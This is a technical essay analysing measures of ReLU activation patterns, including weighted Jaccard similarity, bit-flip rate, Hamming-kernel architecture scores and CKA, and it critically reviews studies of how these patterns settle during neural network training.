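Three of the five patterns occur at both checkpoints, so the plain similarity is 3/5 = 0.60. The weighted similarity is 4/12 = 0.33, because most of the inputs that had pattern A at the first checkpoint have a different pattern at the second, and three more inputs have pattern C.

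The two versions can give very different values. If the counts of two patterns change from (999, 1) to (1, 999), the plain similarity is 1 and the weighted similarity is 0.001. If 990 of 1,000 inputs keep the same shared pattern while the other ten each have a unique pattern that changes to a new unique one, the plain similarity is 1/21, or about 0.05, and the weighted similarity is 0.98. Hartmann and colleagues chose the weighted version because the plain one ignores the counts, so its value depends on the number of inputs.

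If both checkpoints use the same $M$ inputs, the smaller and larger counts, summed over all patterns, add up to $2M$, and the share of the counts that overlap is $2J_W/(1 + J_W)$. A similarity of 0.33 therefore means that 50 percent of the counts overlap and at least half of the inputs changed their pattern. Weighted similarity is easy to misread as the share of inputs that match. Hartmann and colleagues equate a similarity of about 50 percent with half of all pattern occurrences matching those of the trained network, but the formula gives two thirds.

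They also define a measure of pattern changes between consecutive training steps. They describe it as covering both the patterns that appear and those that disappear, but the printed formula subtracts the number of appearances from the number of disappearances and divides by the number of distinct patterns. It therefore measures the net change in the size of the pattern set. In the table, pattern D disappears and pattern E appears, so the formula gives 0 even though two patterns have changed. Adding the two counts instead would give 2/4 = 0.5. The caption of the corresponding plot matches the printed formula, since it refers to a change in the size of the set. A flat stretch in such a plot could therefore hide thousands of replacements.

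### The same inputs at two checkpoints

The bit-flip rate follows each input individually. For $M$ probe inputs and a layer of $d$ units, let $a_s(x)$ and $a_t(x)$ be the patterns of input $x$ at checkpoints $s$ and $t$. The rate is

$$F = \frac{1}{M d} \sum_{x} d_H\big(a_s(x), a_t(x)\big) .$$

The bit-flip rate can detect a change that weighted Jaccard similarity does not. Suppose four inputs have the pattern 100 and four have 010, and the two groups swap patterns between checkpoints. The counts are (4, 4) both times, so the plain and weighted similarities are both 1 and the entropy stays at 1 bit. But two of the three units have flipped for every input, so the bit-flip rate is 2/3.

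Pérez-Corral and colleagues compute the rate after every training batch, in evaluation mode, and average it over layers, weighting each layer equally. Their probe set is a fixed sample of validation inputs, with one fifth as many inputs as a training batch. For a batch of 128, that is about 25 inputs, so a single flip in a layer of 256 units changes that layer's rate by 0.016 percentage points.

Activation patterns can change substantially over training even when the flip rate between consecutive batches is low. If 0.01 percent of states flip at each step, 30 percent will have changed after 3,000 steps if none flip back, but hardly any will have changed if the same few units flip back and forth. Comparing distant checkpoints distinguishes these cases. Units that are off for every input also lower the rate, because they count in the denominator but never flip.

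Bit-flip rate and weighted similarity also respond differently to width. A pattern matches only if every unit has kept its state, so the same flip rate leaves fewer matches in a wider layer. The table shows this for a flip rate of 1 percent, assuming that units flip independently and that every input whose pattern changes gets a pattern not seen before.

| Units in the layer | Inputs with an unchanged pattern | Weighted Jaccard similarity |
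|---|---|---|
| 16 | 85% | 0.74 |
| 32 | 72% | 0.57 |
| 64 | 53% | 0.36 |
| 256 | 8% | 0.04 |

In a real 16-unit layer, the similarity would probably be even higher, because inputs often move to patterns that other inputs have just left. The later blocks of Hartmann and colleagues' residual networks have more filters, so lower similarity there doesn't by itself mean that those layers change more.

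### Why separately trained networks don't match

Jaccard similarity and the bit-flip rate both compare units by index, so unit 5 at one checkpoint must correspond to unit 5 at the other. This holds within a training run, but not between networks that start from different random weights.

The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping the first and third hidden units of the example network, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function it computes. But 110 becomes 011 and 100 becomes 001, while 111 and 010 stay the same. If eight inputs to the original network produce 110 four times, 111 twice, and 100 and 010 once each, the weighted similarity between the original and reordered networks is only 3/13, or 0.23, and the bit-flip rate is 10/24, or 0.42.

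The units in a layer of 64 can be ordered in about $10^{89}$ ways, so two separately trained networks that learned the same function with the same units would almost certainly have them in different orders. Their activation patterns would then appear unrelated. Low similarity between separately trained networks is therefore uninformative.

Activation patterns do avoid another ambiguity of the weights, which comes from rescaling. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the weights considerably but leaves the network's function and all its activation patterns unchanged.

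Pattern entropy and the Hamming distances between inputs' patterns within a network don't depend on the order of the units. One can therefore use these distances to compare different networks, even though the units in one network don't correspond to those in another.

### Ranking architectures before training

One use of these distances is neural architecture search, the automated search for a good network design. Evaluating a design usually requires training it, and one influential early method used 800 graphics processors for 28 days. *Neural Architecture Search without Training* (Mellor, Turner and colleagues, 2021) proposed ranking designs by their activation patterns at random initial weights.

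Their method runs a batch of $N$ images through the untrained network and records each image's pattern $c_i$ over all $N_A$ ReLU units. It then builds an $N \times N$ matrix, the Hamming kernel, which contains the number of units in the same state for every pair of images. The score is the logarithm of the matrix's determinant:

$$(K_H)_{ij} = N_A - d_H(c_i, c_j), \qquad s = \log |K_H| .$$

The determinant is small when the rows of the matrix are similar. With two images and three units, it is $9 - (3 - h)^2$ for patterns at distance $h$, which gives 0, 5, 8 and 9 for distances of 0 to 3. If any two images share a pattern, two rows are identical, so the determinant is 0 and the score is minus infinity. Mellor and colleagues argue that images with similar initial patterns are harder for a network to learn to separate, so a high score should predict high accuracy after training.

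They tested this on collections of architectures whose trained accuracies other researchers had already recorded. Kendall's rank correlation between score and accuracy was 0.55 to 0.61 on NAS-Bench-201, a collection of 15,625 image classifiers, so the score ordered nearly 80 percent of pairs correctly. The correlation was 0.29 on NAS-Bench-101 and 0.22 to 0.47 on five other sets of architectures for CIFAR-10. A correlation of 0.22 corresponds to about 61 percent of pairs ordered correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

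The NASWOT search algorithm scores randomly drawn architectures and keeps the one with the highest score. With 100 candidates from NAS-Bench-201, it took 30 seconds and found networks with an average CIFAR-10 test accuracy of 92.8 percent. The best of 100 candidates averaged 93.8 percent, and an evolutionary search that trained its candidates reached 93.9 percent in 12,000 seconds. A randomly chosen architecture averaged 86.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points. That spread implies that some designs are very bad, so much of NASWOT's advantage over random choice probably comes from avoiding them.

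In another test, replacing the images with random noise had little effect on the score's ranking of ten architectures. The score therefore seems to depend much more on the architecture than on the data, even though the argument for it is about separating inputs.

### Comparison with counting parameters

The formula favours large networks. If a network has twice as many units and each pair of images agrees on the same share of them, every entry of the matrix doubles and the score rises by $N \log 2$. This is about 89 points for $N = 128$ images, while the scores that Mellor and colleagues plot for NAS-Bench-201 on CIFAR-10 range from about 1,300 to 1,700. The obvious check is whether the score predicts accuracy better than the number of parameters (weights and biases), which can be counted without any images.

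In *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero*, Krishnakumar, White and colleagues (2022) compared 13 such training-free scores on 28 combinations of architecture collection and task. The two best overall were the Hamming score and a simple count of the arithmetic operations a network performs per input. The Hamming score's correlation with parameter count was 0.74 on NAS-Bench-101 and 0.95 on NAS-Bench-301, whereas accuracy's was only 0.09 and 0.47.

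Krishnakumar and colleagues also tried to remove such biases from the scores. On NAS-Bench-301, the Hamming score is higher for designs with many convolutions and few pooling operations (which merge neighbouring positions and have no weights). Rescaling the score to remove this bias lowered its correlation with accuracy from 0.49 to 0.03. So on that collection, nearly all of the score's predictive value was tied to the numbers of convolutions and pooling operations, which can be counted directly from the design.

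Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison in *CoRA-NAS*, recomputing the scores of all NAS-Bench-201 architectures under one protocol. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between score and test accuracy (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) and the test accuracy of the top-ranked architecture among 3,000, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Correlation, Hamming score | Correlation, parameter count | Accuracy of choice, Hamming score | Accuracy of choice, parameter count |
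|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.742 | 0.753 | 92.05% | 93.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.767 | 0.728 | 68.74% | 70.73% |
| ImageNet16-120 | 0.768 | 0.691 | 42.58% | 42.80% |

The Hamming score ranks the whole collection better on two of the three datasets, but choosing by parameter count gave a more accurate network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a similarly accurate one on ImageNet16-120. The survey *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023) found that training-free scores generally correlate much less with accuracy among the high-accuracy networks, which are the ones a search has to distinguish. Parameter counts have the same weakness.

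Peng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Neural Network Evaluation with Sample-Wise Activation Patterns*, avoid saturation by listing each unit's states across the batch and counting the distinct lists. If the batch is large enough, the highest possible count is the number of units instead of the number of images, so large networks no longer all get the same count.

In tests by its developers on 500 transformers (the kind of network behind language models), the new score had a rank correlation of 0.711 with performance on language tasks, compared with 0.653 for the parameter count. For 1,000 convolutional networks, the correlation depended heavily on batch size, falling from 0.93 with 8 images to 0.65 with 128.

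This score also favours large networks, because they have more units to count. Peng and colleagues offer a version that multiplies it by a bell-shaped function of the parameter count to steer the search towards a chosen size. That version often correlated better with accuracy, but the improvement comes from information about size, not from the patterns. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, its rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.88 were well above those of the parameter count. But the networks it chose had exactly the same average accuracy and spread as those chosen by parameter count on all three datasets, which suggests they were the same networks.

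Size is less of a problem when monitoring a single network, because the number of units stays constant during training. Any change in the Hamming score must therefore come from the patterns.

### Comparing activation values with CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common way to compare layers of different networks. It uses the values of the units' outputs instead of their on/off states. Let $X$ be a matrix with a row for each of $M$ inputs and a column for each unit of one layer, and let $Y$ be the corresponding matrix for another layer and the same inputs. After subtracting the mean from each column, linear CKA is

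$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If each layer has one unit, CKA is the squared correlation between the two units' outputs.

One can compute the same number from similarities between inputs. The matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ contain a dot product for every pair of inputs. *MIPIC* (2026) gives the general formula, in which a centring matrix $H = I - \frac{1}{M}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ removes the means:

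$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KHKH)\,\mathrm{tr}(LHLH)}} .$$

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred matrices, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. It ranges from 0 to 1, and it doesn't change if all of a layer's outputs are multiplied by the same number, rotated or reflected. Reordering the units is a rotation or reflection of this kind, so the original and reordered example networks have a CKA of 1.

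This makes CKA suitable for comparing separately trained networks. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), Kornblith and colleagues showed in 2019 that CKA could identify corresponding layers in networks trained from different random initialisations, where several other common measures failed.

But CKA changes under other linear transformations, even invertible ones, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) points out. In a ReLU network, some of these can be made without changing the network's output. Suppose a layer has 64 units whose outputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and we multiply one unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100. The network's output and activation patterns stay the same for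 every input, but the CKA between the old and new versions of the layer is only 0.13, because the rescaled unit now dominates the dot products.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating units can have a similar effect and push CKA towards zero. It defines a canonical version of CKA that first removes differences due to scaling, duplication and redundant units. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows analytically that adding strong, task-irrelevant noise also lowers CKA. If two layers share the same $k$-dimensional signal and one also contains such noise, their CKA over $P$ inputs is at most on the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$, which is about 0.1 for 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs.

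CKA can also be too high. With few inputs and many units, even random outputs make every pair of inputs about equally dissimilar, so the centred matrices of two unrelated layers look alike. For two layers of $p$ independent random units and $M$ inputs, CKA is roughly $p/(p + M)$. With 1,000 units per layer, it is about 0.91 for 100 inputs and 0.09 for 10,000. Using more inputs reduces this effect, which resembles saturation in pattern counts.

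CKA is therefore unreliable evidence about behaviour, whether it is low or high. The rescaled network has a low CKA but identical outputs. Changing only the weights after a layer leaves that layer's CKA at 1, however much the outputs change.

Linear CKA also works on the on/off states. The number of units on which two inputs agree is twice the dot product of their patterns, plus terms that centring removes, so CKA on the states is the cosine between two centred Hamming kernels. It does not change when units are reordered or rescaled by positive factors, so it avoids the main weakness of Jaccard similarity and one weakness of ordinary CKA. Duplicated units and small samples would still distort it, and it does not measure how strongly a unit responds once it is on.

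## Following patterns through a training run

Researchers who have followed activation patterns through whole training runs seem to disagree about when the patterns settle. Hartmann and colleagues found that halfway through training, most patterns in the later layers of an image classifier still differed from the final ones. Pérez-Corral and colleagues found that on/off states usually settle well before the weights do. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each group measured and in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

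### Five networks trained on CIFAR-10

Hartmann and colleagues built variants of ResNet-20, a residual network with 20 layers. ConvNet-20 is the same network without skip connections. ToyNet-20 also lacks skip connections, and it has 32 filters in every convolutional layer instead of 16, 32 and 64 in successive blocks. PyramidNet-20 adds filters gradually from layer to layer. The FixUp network uses carefully scaled initial weights instead of batch normalisation.

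One experiment recorded every layer of the first three networks after each of the first 3,000 training steps. Another measured relative pattern entropy at a few points in training, averaged over 25 runs, for networks with 2 to 10 convolutional layers per block. In a third experiment, the researchers trained networks for 200 epochs and compared the patterns of each saved intermediate state with those of the finished network.

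### An early drop in entropy

Before training, relative pattern entropy rises with depth, from about 0.5 in the first layers to about 1 in the last. Within a few steps, entropy drops in all three networks, most in ToyNet and least in ResNet. It is lower still by step 40, when the 25 runs differ most from one another. The largest pattern count in any ToyNet layer fell from 22 million to 3 million after a single step. In some ConvNet layers, one pattern briefly accounted for up to 25 percent of all observations.

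ConvNet and ToyNet then regain entropy slowly over the rest of training. The exact timing is uncertain, because the paper's text and its figure caption list different measurement points. Hanin and Rolnick had earlier seen a similar fall and recovery in the number of regions over the whole input space.

The entropy of the ResNets stays much steadier. It alternates between higher and lower values from layer to layer, although the paper's results and discussion sections contradict each other on whether it is higher or lower in the layers right after a skip connection. In the last block, the relative entropy ends close to 1, so the measurement is saturated and would not show a large change in the true entropy. The measured steadiness is better evidence in the first block, where 16 filters allow only 65,536 patterns.

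Hartmann and colleagues interpret the drop as a temporary loss of expressivity, and suggest that ResNets may be easier to train partly because the drop is nearly absent in them. In his doctoral thesis, *Informationflow in Deep ReLU Networks*, Hartmann (2025) repeated the experiments, added the larger image dataset Tiny ImageNet, and reported accuracies that allow a rough check of this idea. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy for each depth.

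| Convolutional layers per block | ResNet | ConvNet | ToyNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.5% | 88.3% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 90.4% | 90.4% | 90.1% |
| 6 (20 layers in total) | 91.6% | 90.8% | 90.7% |
| 8 | 92.3% | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| 10 (32 layers in total) | 92.6% | 90.5% | 90.3% |

With up to four layers per block, the ConvNets, which have no skip connections, are about as accurate as the ResNets. They are less accurate only when they are deeper. If the early drop alone reduced accuracy, the shallow ConvNets should also be less accurate than the ResNets.

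Cyclic schedules, which raise and lower the learning rate during training, damped the early drop in entropy, but ConvNet-20 reached 89.8 percent accuracy with them and 90.4 percent with the ordinary schedule. Although the difference is small and could be chance, the result doesn't suggest that damping the drop helps. The drop probably accompanies whatever makes deep networks without skip connections hard to train, rather than causing the difficulty.

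### Overlap with the initial patterns

Hartmann and colleagues also used weighted Jaccard similarity to measure how much of the random initial pattern set remained. After the first few steps, the similarity was between 0 and 16 percent, depending on the layer and the network. In ToyNet, it fell to between 1 and 5 percent and later rose to between 4 and 10 percent. ResNet-20 kept more of its initial patterns than ConvNet-20, especially in the first block.

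The overlap was greatest in layers with 16 filters. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that these layers respond to simple features, such as edges and colours, which random weights can easily produce. The overlap could also be due to chance. A layer in the first block has at most 65,536 possible patterns for 51.2 million observations, so even two unrelated sets of counts share many patterns. With 32 filters there are 4.3 billion possible patterns, so chance matches are much rarer.

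A useful baseline would be the similarity between two networks with different random initial weights, since any overlap between them is due to chance. It would also help interpret ToyNet's late increase, which the researchers describe as a rediscovery of initial patterns. The comparison between ResNet-20 and ConvNet-20 is more reliable because their layers have the same widths. As Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge, it is unknown whether the surviving patterns matter for accuracy.

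### Similarity to the finished network

For ConvNet-20, the learning rate stayed constant until epoch 100, when it fell by a factor of ten. It fell by the same factor again at epoch 150.

Within a few epochs, the first block was about 50 percent similar to its final state. By epoch 100, the second block was at about 17 percent, and the last layer had risen only from 5–6 to 6–7 percent. Within a few steps of the learning rate cut, similarity jumped to about 97 percent in the first block, 60 percent in the second and 30 percent in the last. All layers reach 100 percent at the end because the final state is then compared with itself.

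The jump took only a few steps at a tenth of the learning rate. So few small steps cannot move the weights very far, yet they brought the first block almost all the way to its final pattern counts. So before the cut, the weights were probably fluctuating around a nearby state, and the large steps kept switching units whose pre-activations were close to zero. The cyclic schedules support this explanation, since similarity to the final state rose whenever the learning rate fell and dropped when the learning rate rose again.

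Hartmann and colleagues conclude that networks converge from the bottom up, with the layers nearest the input settling first. PyramidNet-20 was an exception and converged more evenly across layers. In the FixUp network, a few layers reached some of their final patterns unusually early. The paper links both behaviours to high accuracy, but the figures in Hartmann's thesis fit that link only for PyramidNet-20, which reached 93.9 percent, compared with 91.8 percent for the ordinary ResNet-20 and 91.5 percent for FixUp. Hartmann is also more cautious about the order in his thesis, where he calls the question of which layers learn first more nuanced than bottom-up or top-down.

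### Sudden changes in every layer at once

In all the networks tracked step by step, the number of distinct patterns occasionally jumped in many layers at the same step. These jumps often came in pairs, with many new patterns appearing at one step and about as many disappearing at the next, or the other way round.

Hartmann and colleagues suggest that unfavourable batches of training examples cause the jumps, and that pattern changes could therefore help to identify harmful data. They did not test this, and the only evidence is that the jumps occur. The jumps come in pairs and the second largely cancels the first, so they don't suggest lasting harm.

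To test this idea, one could reload the checkpoint from just before a jump and apply the original batch, then do the same for each of many randomly chosen batches. If only the original batch produces a jump, the data are responsible. If most batches produce one, the cause is the network's state or the step size.

Large steps can disturb training without any bad batch. In *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a tiny network and certain starting points, a large enough learning rate makes the loss shoot up at the first step of gradient descent and fall to almost nothing at the second. Their gradient descent uses all the training data at every step, so every step uses the same examples. This result makes step size a serious alternative to bad data as an explanation for the jumps in ConvNet-20 and ResNet-20, though it doesn't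 show that step size caused them.

### The regime-change hypothesis

Pérez-Corral and colleagues propose that training has two overlapping stages. In the early stage, activation patterns change a lot. Later, the patterns stay mostly fixed while weight updates refine the affine maps associated with those patterns. They call this the regime change hypothesis.

A local stability result gives theoretical support for tracking activation patterns during training. For almost every setting of the weights and almost every input, no pre-activation is exactly zero. Each pre-activation changes continuously with the weights, so its sign stays the same if the weights change by less than some margin. Because a network has finitely many units, there is a smallest margin, and any weight change below it leaves the whole pattern unchanged for that input.

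The margin can be tiny for an input with a pre-activation close to zero. The result gives no minimum margin for a dataset, and it doesn't imply that training steps ever become small enough to stay within the margins. Pérez-Corral and colleagues recognise that the result doesn't prove their hypothesis, which they base on experiments.

The experiments covered 18 combinations of model and dataset, all trained without a learning-rate schedule. Four are fully connected networks (MLPs), seven are convolutional networks, and seven are transformers, in which only the ReLU units of the feed-forward layers were recorded. The average absolute change of the weights and the bit-flip rate on a fixed set of probe inputs were computed after each batch.

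The two quantities have different scales, so the researchers smoothed each curve with a moving average and rescaled it. If $x_i$ is the smoothed change at batch $i$, and $q_{0.5}$ and $q_{99.5}$ are the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles of the curve, the rescaled value and its mean over all $T$ batches are

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - q_{0.5}}{q_{99.5} - q_{0.5}}, \qquad \mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \hat{x}_i .$$

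AUC stands for "area under the curve". The ratio of the weight AUC to the pattern AUC is above 1 if pattern changes are concentrated in a smaller part of the run. The table gives the result for the configuration with the best validation score in each combination.

| Model | Dataset | Optimiser | Weight AUC | Pattern AUC | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Adult | Adam | 0.32 | 0.30 | 1.07 |
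| MLP | Breast Cancer | SGD | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1.23 |
| MLP | HAR | SGD | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1.05 |
| MLP | MNIST | SGD | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| LeNet5 | MNIST | SGD | 0.63 | 0.20 | 3.15 |
| LeNet5 | CIFAR-10 | Adam | 0.67 | 0.20 | 3.35 |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-100 | SGD | 0.80 | 0.22 | 3.6 |
| ResNet34 | CIFAR-100 | Adam | 0.74 | 0.66 | 1.12 |
| ResNet34 | Tiny ImageNet | SGD | 0.63 | 0.49 | 1.3 |
| EfficientNetB0 | CIFAR-100 | AdamW | 0.58 | 0.18 | 3.2 |
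| EfficientNetB0 | Tiny ImageNet | AdamW | 0.42 | 0.21 | 2 |
| XLNet | SST-2 | AdamW | 0.75 | 0.44 | 1.7 |
| RoBERTa | AG News | AdamW | 0.77 | 0.22 | 3.5 |
| T5 | SQuAD | AdamW | 0.87 | 0.38 | 2.3 |
| GPT-2 | WikiText | AdamW | 0.97 | 0.08 | 12 |
| ViT-B16 | CIFAR-100 | AdamW | 0.87 | 0.08 | 11 |
| Swin | Food-101 | AdamW | 0.86 | 0.12 | 7.2 |
| PyramidViT | Tiny ImageNet | AdamW | 0.69 | 0.07 | 9.9 |

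The mean ratio is 3.85, but four transformers with ratios above 7 pull it up, and the median is about 2.7. Seventeen of the 18 ratios are above 1. The exception is the MLP trained on MNIST, whose low ratio Pérez-Corral and colleagues attribute to strong fluctuations in its patterns during the first batches.

The average ratio for the four MLPs is 1.0, so there's no sign of two stages on this measure. The theory applies most directly to these networks because their activation patterns determine the entire affine map. In a transformer, the recorded units make up only part of the computation.

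### Why the ratio is not a ratio of times

Pérez-Corral and colleagues write in their abstract that pattern changes decay three times earlier than weight updates. In the methods section, they more carefully describe the AUC as a proxy for relative cumulative change, not a direct measure of stabilisation time.

Suppose a run has 100 steps and both curves reach zero at step 50. The weight curve stays at 1 until then, so its AUC is 0.5. The pattern curve is at 1 for five steps and at 0.1 for the next 45, so its AUC is 0.095. The ratio is 5.3, even though weights and patterns stop changing at the same step. An early burst of flips alone can produce a high ratio, because the rest of the curve is scaled relative to that burst.

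The rescaling also subtracts the lowest level of change, so a rescaled value near zero doesn't mean that the patterns have stopped changing. A flip rate that falls from 10 percent to 2 percent per batch gives the same curve as one that falls from 8 percent to zero.

The ratio can also depend on when training stops. If the weights keep changing at a constant rate after the patterns have settled, training for twice as long halves the pattern AUC but leaves the weight AUC about the same, so the ratio doubles even though the patterns settled at the same step.

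The choice of optimiser probably matters too. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes smaller steps as the gradients shrink. Adam and AdamW divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size, which tends to keep the steps near the size set by the learning rate. All seven transformers used AdamW at a constant learning rate. Their weight AUC averages 0.83, compared with 0.28 for the MLPs, and their pattern AUC averages 0.20, compared with 0.29. The transformers' higher ratios therefore come more from weights that keep changing than from patterns that settle sooner.

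The table does support the weaker claim that, in most of the convolutional networks and transformers, flips are more concentrated early in the run than weight movement is. This comparison measures each curve relative to its own lowest and highest levels.

### Settled units and unsettled patterns

This weaker claim is compatible with the low similarities that Hartmann and colleagues found. They compared whole patterns, and a pattern survives only if every unit keeps its state. Hartmann writes the probability that a pattern changes as 1 minus the product of the probabilities that each unit stays unchanged. If 2 percent of the states in a layer of 64 independent units flip, the share of patterns that survive intact is

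$$0.98^{64} \approx 0.27 .$$

Although 98 percent of the layer's individual unit states are unchanged, 73 percent of its whole patterns have changed. If none of the new patterns match old ones, the weighted Jaccard similarity is only 0.16.

The same calculation in reverse uses the ConvNet-20 similarities to estimate roughly what share of units differ from their final state. It again assumes that units flip independently and that changed patterns don't match others by chance.

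| Part of ConvNet-20 | Filters | Similarity before the cut | Units that differ | Similarity after the cut | Units that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 16 | 0.50 | 2.5% | 0.97 | 0.1% |
| Second block | 32 | 0.17 | 3.8% | 0.60 | 0.9% |
| Last layer | 64 | 0.065 | 3.2% | 0.30 | 1.2% |

By this estimate, the three parts of the network look almost equally settled before the cut, so most of the apparent bottom-up order in the similarities could come from the number of filters. After the cut, a real difference seems to remain, since the first block is much closer to its final state than the other two.

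Even that difference is uncertain. Observations in the first block often exchange patterns without lowering the weighted similarity, so the estimates for that block are probably too low. More patterns also stay intact when several units flip together than when they flip independently, which would make all the estimates too low. ToyNet-20, which has 32 filters throughout, would allow a fairer comparison of layers, but Hartmann and colleagues didn't include it in the experiment on similarity to the final state.

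The two groups also measured over different intervals. Pérez-Corral and colleagues compared consecutive batches, whereas Hartmann and colleagues compared each state with the final state of the run, by which time many small changes can add up.

### The effect of the learning rate

A training step can switch a unit on or off for a given input only if it changes the unit's pre-activation by more than that pre-activation's distance from zero. *Exploring neural network training dynamics through binary node activations* (Haasbroek and Davel, 2020) derives this condition for plain SGD with the earlier layers fixed. The change equals the learning rate times a sum over the inputs in the batch that turn the unit on. Making the learning rate ten times smaller therefore makes the band of pre-activations at which a unit can switch ten times narrower.

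In his thesis, Hartmann measures this effect directly. He runs the same inputs through the network before and after a training step and finds the probability $P$ that a layer's pattern changes. He then defines the activation pattern temperature as

$$T = -\log(1 - P).$$

The temperature is 0 if no pattern changes and grows without limit as $P$ approaches 1. In a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, it fell whenever the learning rate fell. Under a one-cycle schedule, which first raises the learning rate and then lowers it, the temperature fell roughly linearly over the whole run. Under a stepwise schedule, it also fell early in training, while the learning rate was still constant. This early decline agrees with the finding of Pérez-Corral and colleagues, who used constant learning rates throughout.

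The temperature was higher in deeper layers and rose abruptly where the number of filters changed. Width again explains part of this, because for independent units the temperature is the number of units times $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the flip probability of one unit. In the plots for the 32-layer ResNet, the temperature reaches up to about 4 in the last ReLU layer and about 0.4 in the first. At those values, 98 percent of the patterns in the last layer change in a single step, compared with 33 percent in the first. But the last layer has 64 filters and the first has 16, so the flip probabilities per unit are about 6 percent and 2.5 percent, which differ by a factor of only about 2.5, while the temperatures differ by a factor of ten.

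To separate the state of the network from the learning-rate schedule, Hartmann froze networks at each epoch and measured how many patterns a single step would change at each of 50 learning rates between 0.0001 and 100. The results changed little after the first few epochs, although a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet slowly became less sensitive at every learning rate. A late fall in pattern changes under a decreasing schedule is therefore mostly an effect of the schedule and isn't good evidence that the network has finished organising its patterns.

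### What small probe sets and smoothing can hide

Pérez-Corral and colleagues used only about 25 probe inputs for a batch of 128, whereas Hartmann and colleagues used all 50,000 training images. Suppose patterns keep changing mainly for a group of difficult inputs that makes up 1 percent of the data. A random set of 25 has a 78 percent chance of containing none of them, and the flip rate would then miss these changes.

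The smoothing window covers 30 percent of an epoch, or about 117 steps for 50,000 images in batches of 128. A single-step jump would appear in the smoothed curve at less than 1 percent of its height. The sudden changes Hartmann and colleagues saw would therefore be almost invisible in the other group's plots.

The two groups also handled batch normalisation differently. Hartmann and colleagues recorded patterns in training mode, while Pérez-Corral and colleagues used evaluation mode. Computing both groups' measures in the same runs, with and without a cut in the learning rate, would show how much each of these choices matters.

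### A network that learns while its patterns keep switching

Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which a network converges although its patterns don't settle. It has two hidden units and learns to separate the points −1 and 1 from the point 0. Its output is

$$f(x) = \max(0,\, wx + b) + \max(0,\, -wx + b) + g .$$

At $x = 0$, both pre-activations equal $b$, so the two units are both on if $b$ is positive and both off otherwise. The outer points each turn on exactly one unit, and their part of the loss always pushes $b$ up. The middle point pushes $b$ down, but only when the units are on. Late in training the downward push is stronger, so $b$ rises when it is below zero, falls when it is above zero, and keeps crossing zero.

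The crossings get smaller, and the loss still goes to zero. With a constant learning rate $\eta$, the loss approaches $5/(\eta t)$ after $t$ steps, provided the weights stay in a region where each outer point keeps one unit on.

The local stability result does not rule out the behaviour in this example. At every step with $b \neq 0$, a small enough change of the weights would preserve the pattern at $x = 0$. But training drives $b$ towards zero, the exceptional case that the theorem excludes. As $b$ approaches zero, the permitted change shrinks too, and the actual steps keep exceeding it.

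Nguyen and colleagues found similar switching in a network with 16 hidden units, trained at a fixed learning rate to distinguish the handwritten digits 3 and 5. In their plots of activation patterns for a few images, some units still turn on and off near the end of training. The plots don't show how common this is across the dataset, so they don't contradict a low average flip rate. Still, they suffice to show that continued changes in the patterns are not a reliable sign of unfinished learning.

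### Which inputs turn a unit on

Another way to follow training is to record which inputs turn each unit on. Haasbroek and Davel call these inputs the unit's sample set. They trained fully connected networks of several depths on MNIST, with 20, 80 or 320 units in each hidden layer, and measured the sample sets on 12,000 held-out images.

Most units' sample sets grew very early in training and then shrank for the rest of the run. They began to shrink at about the time the loss started to fall. The main exception was the two-layer network with 320 units trained with squared-error loss, whose sample sets shrank from the start. In nine-layer networks trained with the same loss, units in the deeper layers were on for almost every image when their sample sets were largest.

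The sample sets shrank fastest in the first hidden layer. With cross-entropy loss, they shrank faster in shallower layers generally. All hidden layers of a network had the same width, so width can't explain this order, although it might in ConvNet-20. The result gives some independent support to the idea that early layers change first, though shrinking doesn't show that a sample set has settled.

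The growth of sample sets might also help explain the early drop in pattern entropy. A unit that is on for 95 percent of the inputs has an entropy of only 0.29 bits. If many units are on for nearly all inputs, few distinct patterns remain. No one seems to have tested this in the networks of Hartmann and colleagues. Those networks use batch normalisation, which recentres each unit's values and may prevent such growth. Their entropy could instead drop because units start to switch on and off together.

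Haasbroek and Davel also measured how closely a unit's state depends on the image's class, which is the digit it shows. Their "predictability" is 1 minus the entropy of the state, in bits, once the class is known. It generally rose during training and was higher in deeper layers, which they interpret as growing sensitivity to class.

This measure is flawed because it compares the remaining entropy with 1 bit instead of the unit's actual entropy. A unit that is on for 2 percent of the images in every class provides no information about the class, yet its predictability is 0.86. Predictability can therefore rise simply because sample sets shrink.

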